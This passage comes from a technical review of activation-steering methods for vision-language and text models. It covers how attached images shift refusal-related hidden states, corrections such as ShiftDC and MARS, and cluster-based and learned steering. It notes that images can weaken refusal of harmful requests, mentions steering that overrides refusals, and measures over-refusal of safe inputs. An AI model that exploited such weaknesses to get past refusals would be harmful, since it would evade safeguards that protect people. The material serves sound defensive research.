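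The separate weights are a plausible cause. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, found that when a model fully shared its weights between image understanding and generation, training a skill in one task consistently improved the same skill in the other. Loosely coupled models showed little or no transfer. The study tested training, not steering, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

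The two studies also disagree less than they first appear to. Zeng and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a weaker form. Average recovery was 104% for text vectors applied to images and 68% for image vectors applied to text. For size, the figures were 112% and 32%. Both studies therefore give more support for steering generated images with text vectors than for steering text with image vectors.

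### Two kinds of spatial direction

Gan and colleagues got some of their best results on spatial relations, whereas Zeng and colleagues' clearest failure was on left versus right. The most likely reason is that their vectors represent different things. Zeng and colleagues subtracted the representations of sentences ending in "left" from those of sentences ending in "right". Gan and colleagues averaged the representations of words such as "on" and "under" and subtracted those of the other words in the sentence. The resulting vector represents spatial language in general, so it can't indicate which answer is correct. At most, it could make the model rely more on spatial information that its hidden states already contain. The larger gains required adding the vector mainly to text tokens, which fits this interpretation.

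Averaging over image tokens is also a problem for left–right position. When a flower moves across a picture, different tokens represent it, but the average over all image tokens may hardly change. Adding one vector to every image token has a similar limitation, because the left and right halves of the picture receive the same vector. Depth, which transferred well, does not have this problem, because a nearby subject covers more tokens than a distant one.

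Averaging over tokens can't be the full explanation, because the left–right vector from text also had little effect on text, where no averaging took place. The task may have contributed. Zeng and colleagues asked for a description of a day in the city that mentioned an object such as a traffic cone, and it rarely matters to such a description which side the object is on.

To compare the general spatial vector directly with a left–right vector, researchers could add each one to the image tokens of the same model and ask the model whether an object is on the left or the right. The general spatial vector should raise accuracy for objects on both sides. A working left–right vector should instead shift answers toward one side, lowering accuracy for the half of the pictures where the object is on the other side.

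## Removing the offset that images add

A fixed offset between text and images cancels in a difference of means, but it remains when researchers compare the hidden state of a single image request with centroids computed from text. Methods that steer only some inputs often rely on such a comparison. The best-studied case is the refusal of harmful requests, where several methods assess an image request by its position along a direction found in text.

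That position is easiest to read on a scale that puts the centroid of harmless text requests, μ₀, at 0 and the centroid of harmful ones, μ₁, at 1:

t(h) = (h − μ₀)·(μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²

If attaching any image adds the same vector m to the hidden state, every reading changes by m·(μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖². A change of +0.6 moves a typical harmless request from 0 to 0.6, on the harmful side of the midpoint, although the request is the same. A change of −0.6 moves a typical harmful request from 1 to 0.4, on the harmless side. The readings stay the same only if m is at right angles to the line between the centroids.

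### Opposite signs in different models

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that images shift hidden states towards the safe side in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They made a text version of each image request by replacing the picture with a caption. A linear classifier trained on the text versions was about 90% accurate on new text requests. On the image versions, it labelled about 95% of harmless requests and 70% of harmful ones as safe. Even blank images caused the shift.

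A classifier trained and tested on the image versions was only about 65% accurate. A constant offset would leave the two classes as easy to separate as before, so it can't be the whole problem.

Their correction, ShiftDC, has the model caption the picture and then process the text version. If s is the vector between the harmful and harmless text centroids, the corrected hidden state is

x′ = x(image) − [(x(image) − x(text))·s / ‖s‖²] s

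Taking the dot product of both sides with s gives x′·s = x(text)·s. ShiftDC therefore moves the image request to exactly the caption's position on the safety scale and leaves its components perpendicular to s unchanged. If the caption omits a weapon in the background, the weapon can't affect the request's position on the scale at that layer.

With ShiftDC, the share of harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered fell from 70.5% to 43.6% in the hardest of three picture formats. The model answered 49.2% of the same requests when they were given as plain text. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of visual skills, barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4. The method's main drawback is having to generate a caption for every request.

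In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found that the offset had the opposite sign in a newer model, Gemma 3 4B. The representations of both safe and unsafe images lay far towards refusal along the refusal direction derived from text.

Both findings may be right, because the direction of the effect depends on the model. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white picture to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, none of which mentioned an image. Of 22 model settings, 10 became stricter, 7 became looser and 5 showed no clear change. Even two editions of Qwen3-VL-8B moved in opposite directions. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 50.3% to 77.6% in the standard edition and fell from 50.8% to 27.8% in the one trained for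 long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues can't explain what determines the direction.

The content of the picture mattered much less. Across the 22 settings, the effect of the blank image correlated at 0.97 with that of a photograph. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings where the comparison was possible.

### Adding and subtracting the offset

To test whether the offset itself changes refusals, Zhang and colleagues averaged the change that a blank image makes to the last input token's hidden state at layer 18 of the standard Qwen3-VL-8B. They then added this average to text requests or subtracted it from image requests, using 100 harmless requests:

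| Input | No intervention | With the image offset | With a random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (vector added) | 44 refused | 65 refused | 39 refused |
| Blank image (vector subtracted) | 81 refused | 64 refused | 79 refused |

So one constant vector at one token produces about half of the image's effect. The rest may come from other layers or from parts of the shift that vary between requests. This is good causal evidence, though only for one model and harmless requests.

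Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, tried subtracting the offset at three layers in each of five models. They used harmful requests that the models refused as text. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 15.9% of them once an image was attached. Subtracting the mean offset, computed from harmless images, at the middle layer raised this to 61.9%, while random vectors of the same length left it at 15.9%. The offset clearly beat random vectors in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

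The gain averaged 41 points when refusals were identified with a list of phrases, but only 8 when a language model judged the responses. The language model also counted softer refusals, so it found far more refusals before the intervention.

Yin and colleagues' results also justify using one vector for many requests, because in all 15 combinations every request's own shift had a positive cosine with the mean shift. But the vector has to come from the model being steered. The offsets of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were almost at right angles, and neither worked in the other model. This is unsurprising, since training models separately doesn't align their coordinates.

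Subtracting the offset may do more than undo the image's effect. In a check with 40 requests, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 10% without the intervention, 32.5% at strength 1 and 72.5% at strength 2. Strength 2 subtracts much more than is needed to cancel the average shift, so the subtraction itself seems to steer the model toward refusal. This is consistent with the offset vector's average cosine similarity of 0.35 with a direction computed from refused and answered text requests.

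### How MARS sets the zero point

D'Incà and colleagues' method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), needs neither captions nor unsafe pictures. They start with 100 harmful and 100 ordinary text instructions, and keep the harmful ones that the model refuses and the ordinary ones that it answers. They then average the hidden states at the last input token within each group, which gives the centroids μ(ref) for refused instructions and μ(acc) for answered ones. The vector d is the difference μ(ref) − μ(acc), scaled to length 1. Because every refused instruction in the set is also harmful, d mixes signs of harm and of a coming refusal.

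Their first attempt strengthened whatever projection onto d a hidden state already had:

h′ = h + α(h·d)d

Suppose a safe image has a projection of 5.0 and an unsafe one 6.0. Steering with α = 1 doubles these to 10.0 and 12.0, which moves both images far towards refusal. Steering Gemma 3 this way at layer 10 made it refuse 96.4% of safe images.

To measure the problem, D'Incà and colleagues used a separation score:

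Sep = average cos(h, d) over unsafe images − average cos(h, d) over safe images

The separation score was low in all three models. The researchers then re-centred the hidden states by subtracting μ(neu), the mean for a set of randomly coloured images without any content, and the score rose in all three. For example, if a safe image has a projection of 5.0, an unsafe one 6.0 and the neutral mean 5.4, re-centring moves the safe image to 5.0 − 5.4 = −0.4 and the unsafe one to 6.0 − 5.4 = +0.6, so the two now have different signs.

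Re-centring helps by putting the zero point between the classes, but it cannot make them easier to tell apart along d. The projections differ by 1.0 both before and after, and the spread within each class stays the same, so d′ does not change. The score rises because a cosine divides by the length of the hidden state, which re-centring usually shortens. If the raw states are 20 units long and the re-centred ones 4, the score for this pair goes from 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 to 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

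Eight coloured images set this zero point almost as well as the 128 that D'Incà and colleagues used by default. With eight, Qwen3-VL refused 77.8% of unsafe images, compared to 78.5% with 128. This makes sense if the offset depends mainly on whether an image is present.

### The gate, the step and the layer

MARS next applies a one-sided gate to the re-centred state h(c) = h − μ(neu):

s = max(0, h(c)·d) d

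For the safe image, s is zero and the model runs as usual. For the unsafe one, s is 0.6d. The size of the step comes from the distance to the nearer text centroid:

r = min(‖h(c) − μ(acc)‖, ‖h(c) − μ(ref)‖)

α = r / (‖s‖ + ε)

h′ = h + αs

Here the text centroids are also centred, and the tiny number ε prevents division by zero. During generation, MARS steers only the first token, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

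D'Incà and colleagues choose the layer by adding three scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the layers:

1. **Consistency** is the cosine between d and the same direction computed from other text instructions.
2. **Separability** is the share of those other instructions that lie nearer to the correct centroid, averaged over the two classes.
3. **Safe margin** is the distance along d from the average safe instruction to the midpoint between the centroids. If the centroids have projections of 2 and 8 and safe instructions average 3, the margin is 5 − 3 = 2.

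The margin is in raw units, so it probably favours later layers, where hidden states tend to have larger norms. On Qwen3-VL, the combined score selected layer 23 of 36. Dropping any one component of the score made no difference in the two Qwen models but could matter a lot in other models. In Molmo2, dropping separability led to a layer at which the model refused 12.3% of unsafe images instead of 68.1%.

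### What MARS achieved

ViSU contains 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images, which the models had to caption. MMMU tests knowledge and reasoning with college-level questions about pictures. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Unsafe refused, before | Unsafe refused, MARS | Safe refused, MARS | Safe refused, MARS without centring | MMMU accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
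| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 63.9 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 14.8 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Before the intervention, the models refused at most 0.5% of safe images. The gains are large for a method developed using only text and coloured squares. Refusals also rose on a collection of unsafe videos with harmless-sounding prompts, from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL3.5.

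Centring was essential in Molmo2, which refused nearly every safe image without it. In the two Qwen models, it was more of a trade-off. Qwen3-VL refused 97.9% of unsafe images and 14.8% of safe ones without centring, and 78.5% and 2.2% with it, which is a narrower gap. This is consistent with re-centring moving a threshold without improving the separation between the two classes. The average coloured square is a convenient place for the threshold, but there is no reason to expect it to be the best one.

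D'Incà and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", but such an answer can still be unsafe. On HADES, a collection of harmful pictures with accompanying text, InternVL3.5 refused 88.3% of requests, but a safety classifier judged only 79.8% of its answers safe. At least 8.5% of the answers were therefore counted as refusals but judged unsafe. The study also lacks a control with random steps of the same length.

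Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its MMMU accuracy even though it refused almost no safe ViSU images. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal. If so, many exam questions must have passed a gate that ordinary photographs with a request for a caption did not. The neutral mean is an average of whole hidden states, so it also reflects the prompt that accompanied the coloured squares, and a very different prompt could shift the projection for reasons unrelated to safety. Centring did not cause the loss, since on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the test, Qwen3.5 scored 24.5% with it and 25.8% without it, compared with 35.6% before any steering. Counting how many MMMU questions pass the gate and how many the model refuses would test whether over-refusal explains the loss.

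### A full step for every input past the gate

The formulas treat a borderline image much like a clearly unsafe one. For a positive projection p, the vector s has length p, and so the step has length

αp = r·p / (p + ε)

Since ε is tiny, this is almost exactly r unless p is also tiny. Dividing by the length of s removes how far past the gate the input was. The strength depends on the distance from the text centroids, not on how unsafe the image appears.

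Suppose the text centroids, centred on their midpoint, lie at −1 and +1 along d, and all images lie 3 units from the line through them. An unsafe image with p = 0.6 is √(0.4² + 3²) = 3.03 units from the refusal centroid, so it takes a step of 3.03. A borderline safe image, with a raw projection of 5.5 and p = 0.1, takes a longer step of √(0.9² + 3²) = 3.13 because it starts further from the refusal centroid. Another safe image, with a raw projection of 5.3 and p = −0.1, does not move. The two safe images start 0.2 units apart along d and end up 3.33 apart.

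This explains part of the remaining over-refusal. An image that doesn't pass the gate gets no step, so the additional refusals of safe images must come from images that pass it. It is unclear whether those images lie just past the gate, where a smaller step might have avoided the refusal, or well inside the unsafe side, where the direction misclassifies them. A full step also doesn't always cause a refusal. Gemma 3 refused only 4.0% of safe images without centring, even though D'Incà and colleagues found that its safe images had positive projections.

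A gradual version would separate these explanations. It could multiply the step by p/p₀ when the projection p is below some value p₀ and apply the full step above it. If over-refusal fell while refusals of unsafe images held steady, the abrupt step would be the cause. If both fell, the overlap between the classes would be the more likely cause.

### Does the step stay in familiar territory?

D'Incà and colleagues call the sphere of radius r around the hidden state a "trust region" and argue that steps inside it stay within the part of the space that their data cover. But the nearer centroid is only one point on the sphere, and a step along d leads to it only if the input already lies on the line through the centroids.

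In the example, the unsafe image moves from 0.6 to 3.63 along d, while the refusal centroid is at 1. On the scale from 0 to 1, the image goes from 0.80 to 2.31. Its distance from the refusal centroid grows from 3.03 to √(2.63² + 3²) = 3.99. A step of 0.4 would have moved it to the centroid's position along d.

The step normally overshoots. Its length is the full distance to the centroid, including the part perpendicular to d, but it moves only along d. The perpendicular part is probably large, because hidden states have thousands of coordinates and images differ in many ways unrelated to refusal. The formula therefore doesn't support the claim. A direct test would measure how far steered states are from the nearest unsteered states of refused image requests.

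These steps nevertheless seem to do little harm. The unchanged MMMU accuracy is weak evidence for this, because accuracy would also stay the same if hardly any questions passed the gate. Removing the gate is a stronger test, since inputs with negative projections then take a full-length step towards acceptance. Without the gate, accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell by only 0.5 to 2.2 points, depending on the model. Steering only the first generated token may limit the damage.

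### Positions before and after fine-tuning

The same scale can show how safety training changes hidden states. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) studied requests to mark a person or object in a picture with coordinates. They fine-tuned two models to refuse harmful requests of this kind and keep answering benign ones. They trained one version of each model to refuse in plain text and another to refuse in its usual output format, with a refusal message and dummy coordinates. The positions below are averages over the middle and upper layers, and the refusal rates are simple averages over three collections of harmful requests.

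| Model and version | Position, harmful requests | Position, benign requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReasoner-7B, before | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2.5% |
| Refusal in plain text | 0.49 | 0.11 | 92.9% |
| Refusal with dummy coordinates | 0.37 | 0.13 | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 0.23 | 0.15 | 9.9% |
| Refusal in plain text | 0.56 | 0.25 | 86.1% |
| Refusal with dummy coordinates | 0.50 | 0.24 | 93.5% |

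Shayegani and colleagues set the scale's 0 and 1 points using text requests and did not re-centre, so an image offset may affect every position in the table. The difference between harmful and benign requests is safer to interpret because both include images, so most of the offset cancels. With plain-text refusals, this difference grew from 0.04 to 0.38 in VisionReasoner and from 0.08 to 0.31 in Qwen3-VL, increases that adding one constant vector could not have caused.

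The fine-tuned models refused most harmful requests at about 0.5, only halfway to the harmful text centroid. Fine-tuning also changed the later layers that turn the hidden state into an answer, so steering an unmodified model to 0.5 might not be enough.

Small differences in position don't reliably predict which version of a model will refuse more. In VisionReasoner, the version with the higher position refused more, but in Qwen3-VL it refused less. The two Qwen3-VL versions also differed in their number of training examples, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The refusal format may also matter. A model about to refuse with dummy coordinates is about to produce its usual kind of output, so its last hidden state may look less like the start of a refusal in text.

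## Moving inputs differently when one direction does not fit them all

MARS sets whether and how far to steer each image, but it pushes every steered image in the same direction. This works badly when inputs need to move in different directions. Suppose half of a class lies at (0, 0) and should move to (4, 0), while the other half lies at (10, 0) and should move to (10, 4). The mean of the starting points is (5, 0) and the mean of the targets is (7, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 2). Adding it moves the two clusters to (2, 2) and (12, 2), each √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 units from its target. Each started 4 units away, so steering closed less than a third of the distance.

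One cluster needs the shift (4, 0) and the other needs (0, 4). These shifts are 5.66 units apart and (2, 2) is exactly halfway between them, so no other fixed vector brings both clusters closer to their targets. Improving on it requires a shift that depends on the input. Researchers have tried splitting the classes into clusters, training a network to predict the shift, and following a curve instead of a straight line.

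### Matching clusters to clusters

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) treats each class as a mixture of clusters. Its method, CHaRS, first runs k-means on the source and target classes separately, which gives K source centroids aᵢ and K target centroids bⱼ. The source and target examples don't have to be paired.

CHaRS then matches the clusters by optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. The match is a table P, in which Pᵢⱼ is the share of all examples that should go from source cluster i to target cluster j. Its rows must add up to the sizes of the source clusters and its columns to the sizes of the target clusters. Among all such tables, CHaRS picks the one that minimises

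Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖² + λ Σ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

The first term is the squared distance travelled. The second, weighted by λ, rewards spreading a cluster over several targets. In the example, the average squared distance is 16 for the intended pairing and 76 for the reverse, so even with λ = 10, about 99.8% of the examples follow the intended pairing.

While the model runs, CHaRS blends the cluster shifts according to where the hidden state x lies:

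x′ = x + α Σ wᵢⱼ(x) (bⱼ − aᵢ)

The weights wᵢⱼ(x) are proportional to Pᵢⱼ exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²) and sum to 1, so source clusters near x count most. With one cluster per class, or with σ so large that distance no longer matters, the formula reduces to the ordinary difference of means.

How far CHaRS departs from using a single vector depends heavily on σ. If σ² is the median squared distance from x to the source centroids, the cluster at (0, 0) gives its own shift a weight of 0.73 and the other shift 0.27. It lands at (2.92, 1.08), which is 1.52 units from its target, compared with 2.83 for a single vector. Abdullaev and colleagues describe σ itself, not σ², as the median squared distance. Taken literally, this would give weights of 0.505 and 0.495 and leave a gap of 2.80, almost the same as with a single vector. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, where an input is often about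 equally far from every centroid, so the blend may stay close to the mean shift under either definition.

CHaRS drops the assumption that one mean represents a class, but it assumes that k-means finds the clusters that matter and that each cluster belongs with a nearby target, neither of which is guaranteed. When Abdullaev and colleagues clustered harmful requests by their hidden states in Gemma 2 9B, they could give the ten clusters labels such as "theft & fraud planning". But in the examples they list, all four requests in that cluster begin with "Outline", and all four in another begin with "Write a", so the clusters may reflect the form of a request as much as its subject.

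The method also needs more data than a single vector does. Dividing the same examples among K equal clusters multiplies the sampling variance of each centroid by about K, if each cluster is as spread out as the full set.

### What CHaRS improves

Abdullaev and colleagues tested whether CHaRS reduces toxic text in three text-only models, using 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke it. They steered the layers in order, computing each layer's clusters after steering the earlier ones. They compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT, an earlier method that fits one affine map (a rescaling plus a shift) from toxic to neutral hidden states. A language model judged the continuations. They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, here sentences from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

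| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, Linear-AcT | Toxic, CHaRS | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, Linear-AcT | Perplexity, CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 14.40 | 14.62 | 15.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 7.7% | 4.8% | 9.17 | 9.32 | 9.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 10.13 | 10.36 | 10.61 |

CHaRS reduced toxicity most in every model. It also raised perplexity most, and in Gemma 2 it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 53.0% to 50.7%, compared with a drop to 51.8% for Linear-AcT. Abdullaev and colleagues write that CHaRS does not degrade general ability, which understates the drop in accuracy. Part of its advantage in reducing toxicity may come from steering the model more strongly.

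A variant keeps only the directions in which the cluster shifts differ most from their average. With K clusters in each class, there are at most 2K − 2 of these directions, however wide the model is. It did slightly better still according to the judge, with 4.5% toxic continuations in Llama 3.

Another of their experiments steered FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. The two classes were 512 captions with and without words for a style. When 44 people compared pairs of pictures, they preferred CHaRS to Linear-AcT on style in 54% of comparisons for "cyberpunk" and 79% for "sketch". They preferred it on fidelity to the caption in 60% and 63%, respectively.

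Unlike the paper's experiment on overriding refusals, these two experiments don't include a one-cluster version of CHaRS. Linear-AcT differs from CHaRS in more than the number of clusters, so these results don't isolate what clustering contributes. Abdullaev and colleagues also didn't test a multimodal LLM.

### Looking for clusters within a concept

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) describe a quick check for clusters. They take the average direction of a concept's hidden states as an axis and plot the share of examples within each cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of it. If the curve rises, levels off and rises again, some examples lie close to the axis and others well away from it, with few in between. The curve for "stripes" at layer 12 of CLIP ViT-B/32, an image encoder, has this shape.

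A smooth curve doesn't rule out clusters, because two equally large, equally tight clusters lie at the same angle on either side of the axis, so the curve rises only once. The mean is least representative in this arrangement, so it is safer to run k-means as well and check whether the clusters reappear in new examples.

When the curve shows several groups, Tang and colleagues scale the hidden states to length 1, cluster them and steer from one group's centroid to another's. This resembles the fine-grained vectors of Khayatan and colleagues. The steering examples, in text and vision, are mostly qualitative, so they don't establish how reliably the method works.

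Another of their results suggests that clustering image representations will be difficult. For each of 1,000 visual concepts, they fitted a region, defined by a range of angles and lengths, to 50 images. They then tested each region on equal numbers of images with and without the concept. In the language model of LLaVA-1.5, only 50.5% of the images inside a region showed its concept, barely above the 50% expected by chance. For groups of related words in a small text-only model, the figure was 78.6%.

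The representations can still contain the information, since Rajaram and colleagues could read image classes from LLaVA-NeXT with linear classifiers. More likely, a concept accounts for only a small part of how images vary, so a region wide enough to hold all its examples also holds nearly everything else. K-means also groups images by overall distance, so it could easily sort them by lighting or layout instead of by concept.

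### Predicting a shift for each input

Parekh and colleagues avoid clusters by computing a separate vector for every training input. Their method, learn-to-steer (L2S), has five steps, which they applied to LLaVA-1.5:

1. Add two opposite completions to each training request. For a harmful request, one completion treats it as dangerous and the other as safe. For a question about law, money or health, one treats it as a matter for a human expert and the other as a matter for an AI.
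2. Subtract the two hidden states at the last token of layer 15. The difference z is the shift this input needs.
3. Record the hidden state c at the last token of the original request, at layer 30.
4. Train a two-layer network g, with 100 units in the middle, to predict z from c by minimising ‖z − g(c)‖².
5. For a new request, compute g(c) once and add αg(c) at layer 15 to every token the model generates.

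Training takes 10 to 20 seconds because LLaVA has already produced all the vectors. The method needs a suitable pair of completions for every training input, so someone has to decide in advance what a good answer to each kind of request looks like. It can shift different inputs differently, but it assumes that a request's hidden state indicates which shift it needs and that new requests resemble the training ones.

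Parekh and colleagues tested L2S on pictures with a sensitive activity written at the bottom. They held out 20% of the 1,531 requests for testing. The requests covered 12 scenarios, of which nine were harmful and three called for expert advice. The unsafe score below is the share of answers that a safety classifier rates as unsafe, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upwards. Each method used the highest steering strength that kept response quality within 10% of the original.

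| Vector added | Unsafe score | Answers that mention an expert | Quality, 0–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 25.0% | 6.92 |
| Random, same length | 0.183 | 22.4% | 6.36 |
| Mean over all requests | 0.161 | 32.9% | 6.61 |
| Mean, harmful-request completions only | 0.089 | 27.6% | 6.42 |
| Predicted by L2S | 0.082 | 39.5% | 6.56 |
| Computed from the request's own completions | 0.094 | 38.2% | 6.49 |

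The mean over all requests did worse than L2S at both preventing unsafe answers and sending people to an expert. A fixed vector from the harmful-request completions prevented unsafe answers about as well as L2S, with no significant difference (p = 0.75), so the advantage of L2S is that it sends people to an expert more often. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 76 such questions, which would mean L2S did this in 30 answers and the overall mean in 25. The random vector achieved nearly half of L2S's reduction in the unsafe score, so some of that reduction comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

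The evidence that a single vector is not enough is that shifts from the same pair of completions had high cosines with one another, while shifts from different pairs had low ones. Differences in wording between pairs could produce some of this contrast, and testing paraphrases of the same completions would show how much. If the pattern holds up, it also suggests a simpler method, in which a classifier recognises the type of request and picks one of three fixed vectors. Without a comparison to that method, it is unclear whether these requests need a network that can predict a different shift for each one.

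### When the mean cancels the answer

The fixed vector failed altogether on questions such as "Is there a couch in the image?" Parekh and colleagues contrasted correct answers with incorrect ones. The table shows accuracy on three sets of questions, which differ in how the absent objects were chosen.

| Absent objects | No steering | Mean shift | L2S | Shift from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
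| Random | 84.1% | 83.5% | 87.7% | 89.9% |
| Common | 80.2% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 88.3% |
| Likely in that scene | 77.0% | 76.2% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

The mean shift loses the direction between "yes" and "no" because the correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half. If y is the vector from "no" to "yes", half of the shifts contain +y and half contain −y, so y cancels out of the mean. Using more examples would make the cancellation more complete. This explanation is simpler than that of Parekh and colleagues, who attribute the problem to the variety of objects.

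To choose the right sign, L2S must predict the correct answer from the model's hidden state. It may therefore act mainly as a trained classifier that steers the model with its prediction. Like SteerVAD with its scene-dependent scaling, L2S still needs to be compared with a classifier that reads the same hidden state and answers directly.

Free descriptions test grounding better than yes-or-no questions, because the model can't just answer yes or no. The gains on free descriptions were smaller. On 500 images, the two measured rates of invented objects fell from 17.3% to 16.1% and from 52.8% to 51.8%, although a language model preferred the steered description in 64% of cases.

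### Training on answers instead of vectors

Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SteerVLM*, train a steering module to produce particular answers, so they never need to specify the right shift. The user supplies two opposite prompts, such as "Bright colors are energizing" and "Bright colors are overwhelming". In every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the module then changes the attention output x to

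x′ = x + λ(g ⊙ s)

A small attention network computes the proposed change s from four vectors: the token's current activation, its activation without steering, and the activations for the two prompts. A second network computes g, which multiplies each coordinate of s by a factor between 0 and 1. All layers share one module, which is 0.14% of the model's size.

To train the module, Siyakumar and colleagues collected 61,391 images and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, write responses that lean towards one prompt of a pair. They adjusted the module until LLaVA gave these responses a high probability. Unlike L2S, this training accounts for how later layers process the change. However, it requires far more data, and the module learns the larger model's standard for a good response along with the intended behaviour. The module must also generalise from a few hundred prompts to whatever users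 write.

SteerVLM scored 0.71 out of 1 on five topics with prompts absent from training. Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition scored 0.57, and the other methods scored between 0.47 and 0.55. In a separate test with 384 examples, SteerVLM scored 0.78 and an ordinary written instruction scored 0.57. Replacing the separate factors in g with one common factor reduced SteerVLM's score to 0.59, so adjusting coordinates individually seems to matter.

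SteerVLM's module was trained to imitate Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which also judged the 384-example test, so the judging may favour SteerVLM. In blind ratings on two topics, people still scored SteerVLM higher than contrastive activation addition, by 7.1 to 6.2 out of 10.

SteerVLM also raised accuracy from 84.5% to 86.4% on questions about whether objects are present. Steering with a plain contrast between the two prompts at every layer reached 84.9%. Contrastive activation addition fell to 56.2%, close to guessing, which suggests that its settings suited the task badly. SteerVLM seems to gain one or two points over simple steering, but it needs a training set and extra passes through the model for each request.

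### Following a curve

Some properties vary by degree, and the hidden states for successive values may lie along a curve. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found this in Llama 3.2 1B, a text-only model. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matched that distribution. As the mean increased from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the hidden states followed a curved path.

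Sarfati and colleagues tried to move the model's estimate from 300 to 500 by adding half of μ(700) − μ(300) at the last layer. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted spread had grown well above 100. When they instead moved along a smooth curve fitted through the intermediate hidden states, the predictions stayed much closer to the intended shape.

A quarter circle shows how this can happen. The straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 units from the centre, while every point on the arc is 1 unit away. If distance from the centre represents a second property, moving along the straight line reduces that property by up to 29%, even though it has the correct value at both ends.

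However, the result is a little surprising at the last layer. Apart from a final normalisation, the next-token scores are linear in the hidden state, so averaging two states averages their scores. For perfect bell curves of equal spread, this gives exactly the right answer. Relative to its peak, the curve around 300 has a log-probability of 0 at 300, −2 at 500 and −8 at 700. The curve around 700 has −8, −2 and 0 at the same points. The averages are −4, −2 and −4, which fit a bell curve around 500 with the original spread.

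But suppose the model overrates very unlikely numbers, so that its scores never fall below −5. The averages are then −2.5, −2 and −2.5, which are nearly flat. Small errors in the tails could therefore cause much of the distortion, and the normalisation may add to it.

The model's predicted spread can also widen without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of a list from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. Steering along the straight path is a mistake if the aim is to change only the mean, but less clearly so if the aim is to imitate how the model adjusts to new data.

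Steering along a curve requires examples at several known values, not just at the two ends. Instead of assuming that a straight move works, it assumes that the property follows one continuous path and that the researcher knows where on that path an input starts. It could suit properties such as brightness, age or the number of objects in a picture, but it makes no sense for categories such as cats and dogs. Sarfati and colleagues tested it only on numbers in text.

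A simple check for a bend is to compare the centroid of the middle examples with the midpoint between the centroids at the two ends, allowing for sampling error. Sarfati and colleagues saw another sign of a bend when a classifier trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate on neighbouring values further along the scale.

### Can the input predict the shift it needs?

With matched pairs, a researcher can test the case for an input-dependent method before steering anything. Let dᵢ be the difference between the target and source states of pair i, and let f(xᵢ) be the shift that a method assigns to the source state xᵢ. On pairs that the method has not seen, compute

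R = 1 − Σ‖dᵢ − f(xᵢ)‖² / Σ‖dᵢ‖²

In the example at the start, the single vector (2, 2) gives R = 1 − 8/16 = 0.5, and separate shifts for the two clusters give R = 1. If clusters or a trained network do no better than the single vector on new pairs, they have captured no usable pattern in the remaining differences, and steering with them will mostly add noise.

A low R alone is not enough reason to reject the single vector. For the most steerable behaviours in Braun's experiments, the individual differences were about twice as long as their mean. The mean shift therefore accounted for only about a quarter of their squared length, but steering still worked.

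It helps to try the single vector and look at the inputs that respond the wrong way. If they share a scenario or fall into one cluster, the easiest fix is to give that group its own vector. Training a network is then worthwhile only if it works better than that.

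## Setting the strength and checking for side effects

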